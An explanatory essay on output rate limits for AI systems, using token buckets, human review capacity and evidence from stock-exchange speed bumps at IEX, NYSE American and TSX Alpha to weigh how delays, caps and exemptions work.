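# Output rate limits for AI: what trading speed bumps and other throttles show

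## Limits on speed and volume: the basic ideas

An output rate limit restricts the speed, frequency or total volume of a system's outputs, whatever their content. Email providers cap the number of messages an account may send in a day, a few stock exchanges hold incoming orders for a fraction of a second, and AI companies limit how much each customer may use a model. An AI system's outputs might be posts, messages, prices or trades. They might also be the steps of an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row, with little human direction.

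A limit on speed or volume can be enforced without judging what the system produces. A cap of twenty messages an hour needs only a counter, whereas a spam filter needs a test for spam, which spammers learn to pass. But the cap blocks the twenty-first message whether it is a fraud or a flood warning, so output limits make sense mainly for harms that come from speed or volume itself. *Move Fast and Break Things* (Chesterman, 2020), a law paper on the problem of speed, gives an example from outside AI. Divorce files were technically public for decades, but hardly anyone looked up their neighbours' because the only copy was on paper in a government office. When computers made the files searchable, that practical privacy disappeared.

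In late 2026 the phrase "speed limit" also came to mean a brake on AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei's company, Anthropic, adopted a 14-day wait before using its new frontier models to help improve later ones. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* describes a bill that would restrict the computing power developers devote to such self-improvement. These rules affect how soon the next model arrives but don't limit the output of existing models, which could still send a million emails a day.

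### Five forms of limit

Suppose a company lets an AI agent write to its customers by email. The company could slow the agent down in five ways.

A fixed delay would hold each message for, say, ten minutes after the agent submits it. This raises latency, the time between an event or request and the response to it, and leaves volume alone: a thousand messages go in and a thousand come out, ten minutes late. A cap on throughput, the number of outputs per unit of time, might allow twenty messages an hour. A quota sets a total for one account or person over a period, perhaps 200 messages a month, and the agent could use up all 200 in the first minute. (The hourly cap would prevent that burst, but it would let 14,400 messages through in a thirty-day month.)

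Batching means collecting the messages and releasing them together, for instance at five each afternoon, so that a message written at nine in the morning goes out no sooner than one written at four. The company or its email provider could also charge for each message. A charge doesn't cap the number of messages. At one cent each, it deters a sender who expects to earn a tenth of a cent per message but has little effect on one who expects to earn a dollar.

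Whoever designs a limit also has to decide what counts as one output and whose outputs to count together. A limit of twenty messages an hour per account is weak if anyone can open fifty accounts.

### How a token bucket works

Software engineers often cap throughput with a token bucket, an imaginary container that gains *r* tokens per minute until it holds its maximum, *b*. Each output uses one token and can go ahead only if the bucket holds at least one. If the bucket held *x* tokens at the last count and there has been no output in the *t* minutes since, it now holds *x* + *rt* tokens or *b*, whichever is smaller.

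Suppose *r* = 2 tokens a minute and *b* = 10. At 9:00 the bucket is full and the agent submits 30 emails at once. Ten leave immediately and empty the bucket. The other twenty are queued and leave one every thirty seconds, the last at 9:10. If the agent then submits nothing for five minutes, the bucket refills and another ten emails can leave together. A stricter limiter would refuse the surplus emails instead of queuing them, and the agent would have to try again.

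The agent can send at most *b* + *rT* messages in any *T* minutes, or 130 in an hour and 2,890 in a day. The long-run rate therefore depends on *r*, and the size of a burst on *b*. With *b* = 1, the device enforces a minimum gap of thirty seconds between messages. If the tokens all arrive at midnight instead of gradually, the device becomes a daily quota. A known weakness of daily quotas is that a sender can spend one day's allowance at 23:59 and the next day's at 00:01.

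A full token bucket adds no delay, so the first message goes out as soon as the agent submits it. This kind of limit therefore doesn't hinder a system that only needs to be first.

### How far machines outrun people

Language models also produce "tokens", but in an unrelated sense of the word. These are short pieces of text, each about three quarters of an English word on average. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, a running set of measurements of AI models, listed the shortest wait for an answer's first token as 0.19 seconds, roughly the time a person needs to press a button when a light comes on.

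MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) gives June 2026 figures for the speed of the text itself, drawing on the same firm's measurements. The table converts some of them from tokens into words and compares them with rough, commonly cited speeds for people. The strongest models of December 2026 came out after this ranking, so the figures show only the rough scale of the gap between models and people.

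| | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult typing | | 40 to 50 | 0.2 |
| Adult reading silently | | about 240 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 212 | about 9,500 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 222 | about 10,000 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 358 | about 16,000 | 67 |
| Mercury 2 (Inception) | 1,075 | about 48,000 | 200 |

A company would need about forty people working without a break to read everything that one copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash can write. Checking is slower than reading, and a common rule of thumb among programmers is to review at most 500 lines of code an hour. The same model writes 500 lines in about 23 seconds, assuming ten tokens a line.

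An AI that writes text quickly can still take a long time to finish a job. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model takes about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A supervisor could monitor one agent working at that pace. But an operator can run many copies at once, and a hundred of them would finish 150 such tasks an hour. In this kind of work, agents outpace a supervisor more because there are many of them than because each one is fast.

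### Three ways speed and volume do harm

Fast or numerous outputs can beat slower competitors, flood a channel, or exceed what people can check. A limit that works well against one of these harms can be useless against another.

In a race, the first to arrive wins, whether by a millisecond or a day, so everyone has reason to spend money on speed that has little other benefit. Chesterman mentions a Chicago company that paid $300 million for a fibre-optic cable to New Jersey to get its data to the stock exchange three milliseconds sooner. A throughput cap doesn't help here, because the winner needs to send only one message. Delaying all the racers equally doesn't help either, because the same one still wins. A delay changes the result only if it affects some participants and not others, or if something useful can happen while the racers wait. Batching addresses the problem more directly by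 removing the reward for arriving early within the batching interval.

Flooding an inbox or a public comment page with too many items stops people finding what they need, even if each item is lawful and well written. A throughput cap, a quota or a price helps, but delaying every item by an hour does not, because the total stays the same. A quota treats all senders alike, while a price favours those who gain more from each message, and they are not always the senders readers would choose.

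Human checking starts to fail when outputs arrive faster than review capacity, the amount of human reviewing time available per period at the depth the task requires. Suppose an agent proposes 50 changes a day to a company's software and the staff can properly examine 20. The backlog grows by 30 a day and reaches 300 after ten working days. More likely, there is no visible backlog because the staff begin to approve changes they have not really read. The natural remedy is a throughput cap of 20 a day or fewer, a number that depends far more on the reviewers than on the agent. A fixed delay on every change only postpones the backlog. Delays are useful for rare, high-stakes actions, such as a large payment, where an hour's hold gives someone the chance to cancel.

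### Races on a stock exchange

Stock exchanges have long experience with slowing down automated trading. An exchange keeps an order book, which is the list of all open offers to buy or sell a share. It ranks these offers by price and, at the same price, usually by time of arrival.

Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $10.00 and the lowest offer to sell one is $10.02. The two-cent gap, called the spread, is a common measure of trading cost because an investor who buys a share and immediately sells it loses that much. Both offers may come from the same market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and to sell and earns the spread. A market maker who buys 100 shares at $10.00 and sells them at $10.02 earns $2.

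Now some news makes the share worth $10.10. The offer to sell at $10.02 is now a stale quote, meaning its price does not yet reflect the news, and the market maker rushes to cancel it. A high-frequency trader, a firm whose computers trade in fractions of a second and which profits partly from being faster than others, also rushes to buy. If the buy order reaches the exchange before the cancellation, the fast firm gains $8 on 100 shares and the market maker loses $8, as much as it earns from four ordinary round trips. Economists call this kind of trade latency arbitrage. The market maker's loss is an example of adverse selection, the cost of trading with someone who has newer or better information.

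Market makers who expect such losses protect themselves with a wider spread, so ordinary investors pay more to trade even though they aren't competing on speed. The time differences involved are tiny. The best-known deliberate delay, at the American exchange IEX, lasts 350 millionths of a second, several hundred times less than a human reaction. Chesterman, who puts fast traders' share at around half of all trades by volume in American and European markets, notes the argument that they add buyers and sellers and help prices reflect news. A limit on speed could reduce those benefits.

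### Two early arguments

*Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*, an April 2023 letter on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests putting limits at the interface through which other programs call a language model. It proposes a small tax on each call, similar to the Tobin tax that some economists want to levy on currency trades, and a minimum reaction time.

Slesinsky points out that in ordinary chat the model does nothing between messages, so the person can take as long as she likes to decide what to do next, or close the window. She loses that chance when a program calls the model in a loop. Both limits would affect chat much less than loops. A two-second delay would hardly bother someone asking questions, but it would add about 33 minutes to an agent's run of 1,000 consecutive calls. Slesinsky also warns in the letter that models could react to each other in a marketplace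 or forum and set off a cascade before anyone notices, and argues that speed is more practical to regulate than intelligence because anyone can measure a delay or count calls, while researchers have no agreed measure of machine intelligence.

Exchanges had used deliberate delays for years by 2023, so the letter is wrong that financial markets have no limits on reaction time. If anything, this helps the proposal, because those delays provide evidence. A harder problem is that a tax or delay at a company's interface does not reach open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Slesinsky could reasonably treat these models as cheaper but worse, but one of them, gpt-oss-120b, was the second-fastest of all models in MEO Advisors' June 2026 ranking.

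Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, was more sceptical of slowing things down. Chesterman's paper opens with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points within fifteen minutes and then recovered half the loss in ninety seconds. In one fourteen-second period, high-frequency traders passed more than 27,000 futures contracts back and forth, almost half of the total volume. Regulators responded by extending circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large price move. These are emergency stops rather than standing limits, but they also give people time to react. Exchanges introduced them after the 1987 crash so that frightened people could calm down, but Chesterman points out that trading programs generally do not panic.

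In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with contributing to the crash. They said he had placed some $200 million of fake orders, modified them 19,000 times and cancelled them before anyone could trade against them. Chesterman takes this to mean that the algorithms were hardly to blame, which seems right as far as intention goes. Still, a limit on messages could obstruct a scheme that needs 19,000 changes to its orders, whether or not anyone had recognised it as fraud.

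Chesterman argues more broadly that speed can make harm "uncontainable, unstoppable, or undetectable", and that slowing decisions mainly helps with stopping it. Slowing helps less with containment, and Chesterman expects efforts to slow the flow of false or illegal material across borders to be a short-term fix at best. It also helps less with detection. When pricing programs settle on high prices without any agreement between their owners, a time lag might weaken the pattern, but a regulator would still find no agreement to prosecute. Chesterman thought in the paper that current ways of slowing decisions were "unlikely" to address all the problems of AI speed, but concluded in *Speed*, a later book chapter (Chesterman, 2021), that they "will not".

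Chesterman has two further objections: that slowing a system may destroy what makes it valuable, and that the approach is unsustainable because processors keep getting faster. The first is hard to answer in general because it depends on how much of the benefit comes from speed. A chatbot that answers two seconds later is still useful, but a trading program with the same delay may not be. As for the second, a ten-minute hold lasts ten minutes on any chip, so faster processors do not by themselves weaken the rule. They do increase the amount of work an operator gives up by complying, which increases the reward for evading the rule or lobbying to repeal it.

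## The 350-microsecond delay at the IEX stock exchange

Every order sent to IEX passes through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre before it reaches the exchange's computers in New Jersey, which delays it by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Traders call a deliberate delay like this a speed bump. IEX started in October 2013 as a private trading venue and became a full exchange in 2016. Economists have used that change, and a nearly identical delay introduced at another exchange a year later, to test whether slowing orders down helps investors.

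### One race for a stale quote

Suppose a market maker is offering 100 shares of the stock from the earlier example at $10.02, this time on a small exchange, when news pushes the price on Nasdaq, a much larger exchange, to $10.10. The exchanges keep their computers in different New Jersey towns. A message takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between them, according to *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), a federal appeals court's opinion in a dispute over IEX.

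Suppose the high-frequency trader's order to buy reaches the small exchange 200 microseconds after the jump, and the market maker's cancellation arrives eight microseconds later. The trader gets the shares, sells them on Nasdaq and makes $8, as before. Eight microseconds is a realistic margin, since races on the London Stock Exchange most often lasted five to ten microseconds, according to measurements cited in Zhu's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System*.

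If the small exchange delays every message by 350 microseconds, the order to buy arrives at 550 microseconds and the cancellation at 558, so the trader still wins by eight. If *f* is the fast trader's travel time, *m* is the market maker's and *D* is the delay, the trader wins when *f* + *D* < *m* + *D*, which is the same as *f* < *m*, however long the delay. Aldrich and Friedman (2017) also argue in *Order protection through delayed messaging* that IEX's coil of cable gives slow traders no protection on its own.

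The protection comes from pegged orders. A trader who places one tells the exchange to keep the order at, say, the lowest selling price on any exchange in the country, and the exchange's software moves the order whenever that price changes. IEX receives price data from other exchanges without passing it through the coil, and it needs about 300 microseconds to detect a change and move its pegged orders, according to Peng, Guo and Meng in *IEX's Speed Bump and Its Effect on Adverse Selection*. If the market maker had pegged the offer, IEX would have raised it to about $10.10 while the fast trader's order was still in the coil.

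| Microseconds after the jump on Nasdaq | No delay | Equal delay for every message | IEX with a pegged offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange reprices the offer | never | never | 300 |
| Fast trader's order arrives | 200 | 550 | 550 |
| Market maker's cancellation arrives | 208 | 558 | not needed |
| Fast trader's profit | $8 | $8 | none |

If a fast trader's signal takes *f* microseconds to travel, the delay adds *D*, and the exchange takes *r* to reprice, the trader gets the stale price only when *f* + *D* < *r*. With *D* at 350 and *r* at 300, that can't happen, even if *f* is zero.

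Many writers, including Zhu, call IEX's delay symmetric, meaning it applies to every message. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023), a review of the research, classes it as asymmetric in practice because the repricing of pegged orders isn't delayed. That seems the better description. An ordinary offer at a fixed price gains nothing from the delay, since its owner's cancellation is delayed too.

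### Prices that are about to change

A trader can avoid this protection by acting before the best price changes. Exchanges usually don't all change their prices at the same instant. The sellers at $10.02 disappear from one exchange, then another, over a few thousandths of a second, and a firm that spots the pattern early can get its order through the cable before IEX has a change to react to. IEX's midpoint pegged orders are priced halfway between the best buying and selling prices. Peng and colleagues report that the share of these orders that suffered adverse selection rose from 3% in January 2014 to 11% in July.

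IEX responded by forecasting price changes. Its "crumbling quote signal" counts how many other exchanges still show the best price and checks whether any have just stopped showing it. When the software predicts an imminent change, IEX restricts trading against some pegged orders. In the March 2017 version that Peng and colleagues describe, the restriction lasts two milliseconds (thousandths of a second) or until the price changes. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American exchanges, let IEX use the same technology for orders that other traders can see.

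In the data behind that decision, according to Rosenbaum, the signal was on for 0.007% of the trading day, about 1.6 seconds out of six and a half hours, yet 24% of trading on IEX took place while it was on. This suggests that IEX had found the right moments, because few ordinary investors could trade at those moments except by luck. Still, unlike the coil, which delays all orders alike, the signal is a guess about which trades will turn out badly for the person on the other side. Some guesses will be wrong and will block harmless trades.

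Pegged orders also have a drawback for the people who use them. Other traders can't see these orders, and exchanges rank them behind visible orders at the same price. American share prices move in whole cents, so ties are common and a place in the queue matters. Aldrich and Friedman built a mathematical model in which investors choose between trading at once and waiting with a pegged order for a better price. In the model, when the exchange protects pegged orders, more investors generally use them, fewer firms hunt stale quotes relative to the number making markets, and trading costs fall. Waits also get longer, and under some assumptions the benefits shrink or reverse. At IEX, pegged orders accounted for about 69% of the December 2016 volume in Aldrich and Friedman's data, which leave out orders that IEX could pass on to other exchanges.

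### IEX becomes an exchange

When IEX became a full exchange in 2016, it moved shares onto the new system in stages, alphabetically by ticker symbol. This helped researchers because a company's place in the alphabet has little to do with how its shares trade. Trading in the shares not yet moved therefore shows what would probably have happened to the others without the move.

Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, used this rollout for a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the shares that hadn't moved from the change over the same days in those that had. In a made-up example, if the average spread fell from 2.0 to 1.8 cents for the shares that moved and from 2.0 to 1.9 cents for the others, the estimated effect of the move would be a fall of 0.1 cent, because the other 0.1 cent would have happened anyway.

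Trading costs fell on average, and fell more for shares already traded heavily on IEX. Adverse selection also fell, as one would expect if fewer firms were picking off stale quotes.

The results on price discovery, the process by which news gets into prices, were more mixed. Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* quotes Hu's conclusion that it improved overall on several measures, including how quickly a share's price absorbed news about the whole market. But for the shares with the most past trading on IEX, whose trading costs also fell most, each price change became a better predictor of the next. Prices that have fully absorbed the news shouldn't be predictable in this way.

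Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain, whose 2020 study Aramian and Comerton-Forde summarise, also found that spreads narrowed across the whole American market. This was true of both quoted spreads and effective spreads, which economists calculate from actual trade prices. Peng and colleagues compared ten American exchanges in early 2017 and found that IEX had some of the lowest adverse selection for shares in small and medium-sized companies. For large companies, the ranking depended on how long after each trade they measured the price.

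The improvement is hard to attribute entirely to the delay, because IEX had used its coil since 2013. In 2016 IEX's legal status changed, and other exchanges had to take its displayed prices into account. Hu suggests that the improvement may partly reflect lower "sweep risk", roughly the danger that one large order will take offers on several exchanges almost at once. The rollout therefore measures the effect of a delayed exchange joining the national market, which isn't quite the same as the effect of slowing down a fast one.

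### The same delay at NYSE American

NYSE American, a small exchange in the New York Stock Exchange's group, introduced its own 350-microsecond delay in July 2017. If the length of a delay determined its effects, the effects there should have been similar to those at IEX.

Zhu studied daily trading records around IEX's entry and NYSE American's change, and found that the two had different effects. After IEX's entry, trading became cheaper and prices reflected news better across the market, with fewer signs of firms picking off stale quotes. The gains were larger for volatile shares and on exchanges close to IEX. After NYSE American's change, Zhu found no significant difference in trading costs or price discovery, either on that exchange or elsewhere. The exchange's designated market makers, firms that commit to supporting trade in particular shares, benefited most.

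Aldrich and Friedman report that NYSE American also offered pegged orders, so a lack of repricing does not seem to explain why its delay had different results. Zhu points to smaller differences in design and to geography, and IEX had warned that the delay might not work from another location. Location could matter because it changes how long orders and price data take to reach the exchange. Suppose a fast trader's order can reach the exchange 185 microseconds after a price change elsewhere, while the exchange's own data take 341. A 350-microsecond delay then gives the exchange 194 microseconds to recalculate and reprice before the order arrives. IEX's entry point lies between the two largest exchanges, 21 miles from the New York Stock Exchange's data centre and 16 from Nasdaq's, which are 35 miles apart.

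The exchanges' difference in size could also explain the contrast. In October 2019 NYSE American handled 0.2% of American share trading by value, against 3% for IEX, so the effect of even a successful delay there might have been too small to show up in the statistics. The comparison still shows that knowing a delay lasts 350 microseconds is not enough to predict its effect.

A 2020 study by Shkilko and Sokolov, which Zhu describes, provides some evidence about the mechanism. When rain disrupted the microwave links of the fastest traders, adverse selection and trading costs fell. The rain removed one group's speed advantage over the rest, which an equal delay doesn't do.

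Zhu also studied two other exchanges in the New York group that moved to a faster trading platform, and found no significant improvement in trading costs or price discovery. Chesterman's worry that slowing a system may destroy what makes it valuable therefore hardly applies to the last few microseconds of stock trading. However, the early move from human brokers to electronic trading, which cut delays from seconds to milliseconds, did bring large benefits.

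### Whether delays reduce spending on speed

If firms kept buying faster equipment, a delay might protect investors without ending the wasteful race for speed. This spending is hard to observe because firms keep their technology secret, so Khapko and Zoican (2019) built a laboratory market to study it in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*

In one experiment, 56 management students at the University of Toronto traded in groups of three for 32 rounds. Each round offered a stale quote worth 100 units of play money, later exchanged for Canadian dollars. The student whose order arrived first won the whole prize, unless a computer playing the market maker had already cancelled the quote, in which case nobody won. Before each round, the students received 10 or 20 units, which they could keep or spend on speed. In one version, spending all 20 cut a student's expected delay from five seconds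 to two.

The arrival times were random, so speed improved the odds without guaranteeing a win. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ be the three students' speeds, in expected arrivals per second, and *c* the computer's. Under the exponential distribution that Khapko and Zoican used, the first student's chance of winning is

*s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *c*).

If the exchange delays everyone by *D* seconds, all four clocks start later and the formula stays the same. If it delays only the students, the computer has *D* seconds to cancel before the students' clocks start, and the chance that it still hasn't cancelled by then is *e*^(−*cD*). Each student's chance of winning and the benefit of buying more speed are both multiplied by that factor. A delay as long as the computer's average cancellation time would cut both to 37% of their original values.

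The students' spending changed in the direction the theory predicted. With no delay, they spent 75% of their money on speed. A symmetric delay made no real difference. An asymmetric delay, which let the computer cancel at once, cut spending by about a fifth, to roughly 60%. Making that delay two seconds longer reduced spending by a further 8.33%. Khapko and Zoican had also expected random delays to encourage spending, because a fast student could hope for a rival to draw a longer wait, but they found no difference between random and fixed delays.

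Most of the spending continued despite the delay because the students were racing each other as well as the computer. Whenever the quote was still available after the delay, the fastest student took everything. Students playing for small sums over several seconds may not behave like trading firms. The experiment also had only one exchange, while real firms can use their fast equipment on exchanges that have no delay.

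### A small exchange in a fast market

IEX handles a small share of American trading, and fast firms can still race for stale quotes almost everywhere else. This limits nearly everything economists have learned from IEX. Aramian and Comerton-Forde put its share at 2.1% and consider the evidence on market-wide effects inconclusive, partly because the share is so small. IEX has since grown, and OCC (2026), the clearing house for American options, reports that it handled more than 4% of all US share trading and about 8.5% of trading on exchanges in the third quarter of 2026.

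A delay at one exchange may also shift the problem to another. *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity, and Price Discovery* (Brolley and Cimon, 2020) presents a model in which fast speculators leave the delayed exchange for its conventional rival. Spreads narrow on the delayed exchange and widen on the rival, and total welfare falls. In this model, an exchange competing with a conventional rival adopts a delay only if its market share is low enough. If that is right, the exchanges that choose delays are small, and we can't learn much about a large one from their experience. Zhu's theoretical model is also less favorable to delays than Zhu's data. It predicts that when one of two exchanges adds a delay, price discovery improves but trading costs rise.

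Nobody has tried the same delay on every American exchange. A universal delay would prevent traders from racing on exchanges without one, but Aramian and Comerton-Forde worry that widespread delays would make an already fragmented market harder for brokers to navigate. Large exchanges also have a commercial reason not to add a delay, since high-frequency traders bring them much of their volume and might take it elsewhere.

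### The one-millisecond rule and the options exchange

IEX could become an exchange in 2016 only because the SEC reinterpreted the word "immediate". Under Rule 611, an exchange generally may not execute a trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying if the better price is immediately available. The SEC had previously read this to exclude any "intentional device" that delayed a response (SEC, 2016), so other exchanges could have ignored IEX's prices. The new interpretation allows *de minimis* delays, meaning delays too small to matter legally. Aldrich and Friedman give the threshold as one millisecond, about three times IEX's delay.

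A millisecond is negligible to anyone placing an order by hand. But IEX's delay works because it is longer than the 300 microseconds that its own software needs, so a delay that the law treats as negligible can still decide a trading race. The SEC has been warier of longer delays that openly favour one side. In February 2020, as Zhu recounts, it rejected as discriminatory a four-millisecond delay at the exchange EDGA that would have exempted market makers' cancellations.

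The one-millisecond threshold may soon matter less, because the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611 in 2026 (Law360, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*). Without the rule, other exchanges would no longer have to respect IEX's prices, whether or not they are delayed. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, reports that an SEC official expected the repeal in the first quarter of 2027.

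IEX has extended its design to options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. American exchanges list about 1.5 million of them, compared with 11,000 shares. A single move in a share's price can make hundreds or thousands of option quotes outdated at once, so market makers have far more quotes to update and fast traders have more outdated quotes to trade against. IEX Options uses the same 350-microsecond delay. Its software monitors eleven other exchanges and cancels or reprices the quotes of market makers that opt in when a loss looks imminent.

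The SEC approved IEX's plan for an options exchange in September 2025. Citadel Securities, a high-frequency trader and market maker that handles about 30% of American trading in options on shares, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the approval. In 2022 it had lost a similar case over IEX's share trading. Citadel argued, among other things, that the SEC had no trading data showing that latency arbitrage existed in options. The court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. Judge Rosenbaum relied on letters from five options market makers, one of which said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. She also noted that IEX's options exchange had no trading data of its own because it hadn't opened.

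The ruling is weaker evidence for the delay than it might seem, because the court considered only whether the SEC had acted reasonably, under a test that Rosenbaum calls "exceedingly deferential". IEX estimated that its protection would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, while Citadel pointed to certain options for which the figure reached 0.2%. Citadel also suggested, without offering evidence, that ordinary investors trade most actively at those times. IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, so this claim can now be tested against its trading records.

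## Delays that exempt some traders: TSX Alpha and Eurex

IEX lets only its own software skip the delay. A few other exchanges let market makers skip the delay too, so they can cancel a stale quote while a fast trader's order is still waiting. TSX Alpha, a small Canadian share exchange, has done this since 2015, and Eurex, a German exchange for options and other derivatives, since 2019. But market makers can also use their head start against ordinary investors, and economists disagree about how much that costs.

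### The relaunch of TSX Alpha

TMX Group, which runs the Toronto Stock Exchange, relaunched its smaller exchange Alpha on 21 September 2015 with a random delay of one to three milliseconds. The original plan was for 5 to 25 milliseconds, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Notice of Approval of Proposed Changes to Alpha Exchange Inc* (2015).

Traders could place and cancel large passive orders without the delay. A passive order waits on the exchange for someone else to trade with it, while an aggressive order trades at once against an offer that is already there. To get the exemption, a trader had to mark the order "post-only", meaning the exchange would reject it if it would trade immediately. The order also had to meet a minimum size, 500 or 700 shares for most companies, and it carried a higher fee.

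Alpha reversed its trading fees on the same day. Many exchanges charge the trader who sends an aggressive order and pay a small rebate to the trader whose passive order was waiting. Alpha began to pay the aggressive side and charge the passive side, which is known as inverted fees. Inverted fees appeal to brokers who handle small orders for individuals, because these brokers can collect the rebate.

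Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares, and three exchanges, including Alpha, each show 1,000 for sale at $10.02. The fund's broker sends orders to all three at once, which traders call spraying. The two ordinary exchanges fill their orders immediately, but Alpha holds the third for, say, two milliseconds. A fast market maker on Alpha sees the two trades, guesses that someone is buying a large number of shares, cancels its offer at $10.02 and posts one at $10.03. The fund pays $10 more than it expected for the last 1,000 shares.

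This is usually called quote fading. If Alpha's delay always lasted exactly one millisecond, the broker could send the other two orders a millisecond later so that all three took effect together. Because the delay is random, the broker can't time them this way.

The market maker can reasonably argue that somebody who buys 3,000 shares in an instant may well want 30,000, and that the price will probably rise. But the fund is not exploiting a stale quote, because the price was up to date when the broker sent the orders and the only news since then is the fund's own purchase. Whether Alpha's exemption was a good idea depends a lot on whether market makers should be able to withdraw their quotes in response to that kind of news.

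### The dispute over Alpha's effects

Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that fast market makers on Alpha behaved like the one in the example, cancelling their offers after seeing trades elsewhere. To separate the effect of the delay from that of the new fees, they compared Alpha with CX-2, another Canadian exchange with nearly identical fees and a similar market share but no delay. Fast market makers' realised spread, which is what they keep after the price has moved, was over a cent higher on Alpha than on CX-2. Slower market makers did worse on Alpha. These differences appeared only while exempt orders were present.

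Large orders also shifted to the other exchanges, where market makers faced more adverse selection and widened their spreads. Alpha's market makers did not narrow theirs. A market maker that alone offers the best price gains little from the exemption, because there is no earlier trade elsewhere to warn it. Chen and colleagues conclude that total trading costs rose. Le Moign's *Securing Passive Liquidity* (2024) gives their estimate as a 0.6 basis point (0.006%) increase in the spread, or about $6 for buying and later selling $100,000 worth of shares.

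Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018) studied the same relaunch in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* and found no such increase. Two of them worked at Canada's central bank and three at the trading industry's regulator, whose records identify the desk behind each order. These records let them distinguish individuals' orders from institutions' more reliably than public data would. Their sample covered 240 shares in the main Canadian index from July to December 2015, excluding the month around the relaunch, with American shares as a comparison group.

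Trading costs across the Canadian market did not change materially, and effective spreads narrowed slightly. The average trade grew by about 5% across the market and from 150 to 260 shares on Alpha. Anderson and colleagues then compared traders who often sent aggressive orders to Alpha with those who rarely did. The frequent users got more of their orders filled and traded in larger pieces. Among institutions, though, the frequent users paid slightly wider effective spreads, and prices moved against them slightly more. Some may have accepted this because building a position in fewer trades is simpler and leaves less time for the price to change unfavorably.

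The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Differences in samples and comparison groups could produce or remove an increase as small as 0.6 basis points. There is stronger evidence that fast market makers gained from seeing large orders coming, and the slightly higher costs that Anderson and colleagues found for institutional users are consistent with this. It remains unclear whether trading became more expensive across the market as a whole.

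### Why the relaunch is hard to judge

Alpha changed so much on one day that a comparison of trading before and after captures only the combined effect.

| Change on 21 September 2015 | What it might do by itself |
|---|---|
| Random delay with exemption | Protect fast market makers; leave large sprayed orders partly unfilled |
| Minimum size for exempt orders | Make offers and trades larger |
| Inverted fees | Attract individuals' orders; discourage market makers from posting offers |
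| Loss of order protection | Let brokers ignore Alpha's prices |
| New trading software; closure of TMX Select, a sister exchange | Move orders between exchanges for unrelated reasons |

Alpha lost order protection, so brokers no longer had to send orders there when it showed the best price. Order protection is the Canadian counterpart of the American rule that IEX's delay was short enough to satisfy. Alpha's share of Canadian trading dropped from just under 15% to about 4% in a week and recovered to 8 or 9% by December. The delay, the fees or the loss of protection could each explain the drop.

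Anderson and colleagues attribute the larger trades to the minimum order size, so this benefit did not come from the delay. An exchange could require large offers without delaying anyone.

The comparison with CX-2 accounts for the fees fairly well, and Chen and colleagues also found that losing order protection had made little difference. But market makers chose when to post exempt orders, and those times may have been unusual in other ways. A comparison of two small exchanges also can't show what happened to costs across the market. Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that research on Alpha has not isolated the delay's effect.

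### A model of traders moving between exchanges

The main theoretical objection to exempting market makers is that speculators would move to ordinary exchanges, as Brolley and Cimon predict in *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity, and Price Discovery*.

In the model, news will soon move a share's value up or down by an amount *σ*, and speculators can pay to learn the direction early. An order sent to the delayed exchange has a probability *δ* of being held until the news is public and the market maker has changed the price. The length of a delay therefore matters only relative to how long the information stays private. If it stays private for between 5 and 10 milliseconds, a delay far below 5 milliseconds has almost no effect (*δ* = 0), and one above 10 makes the information worthless (*δ* = 1).

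Suppose a speculator knows a share's value will rise by *σ*, and the market maker is selling at *s* above its current value. The speculator gains *σ* − *s* on the ordinary exchange but expects only (1 − *δ*)(*σ* − *s*) on the delayed one, because with probability *δ* the order is held up and earns nothing.

As a made-up example, suppose *σ* is 10 cents, *δ* is one half, and *s* is 4 cents on both exchanges. A speculator expects to earn 6 cents on the ordinary exchange and 3 on the delayed one, so speculators move to the ordinary exchange. The market maker there loses more often and raises *s*, while *s* falls on the delayed exchange. If *s* reaches 6 cents on the ordinary exchange and 2 cents on the delayed one, speculators expect to earn 4 cents on either and have no reason to keep moving. Ordinary investors can now trade more cheaply on the delayed exchange, at the risk that the price changes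 while they wait, but those who stay on the ordinary exchange pay 50% more than before.

The finding that total welfare falls is less certain than the finding that traders move, because in a 2018 draft welfare could rise if there were many speculators. The draft also predicts that an owner of both exchanges would choose the longest possible delay, while an independent exchange would choose a shorter one. Alpha's owner also owned the main exchange and first asked for a delay of up to 25 milliseconds, which is consistent with the prediction but is only one case.

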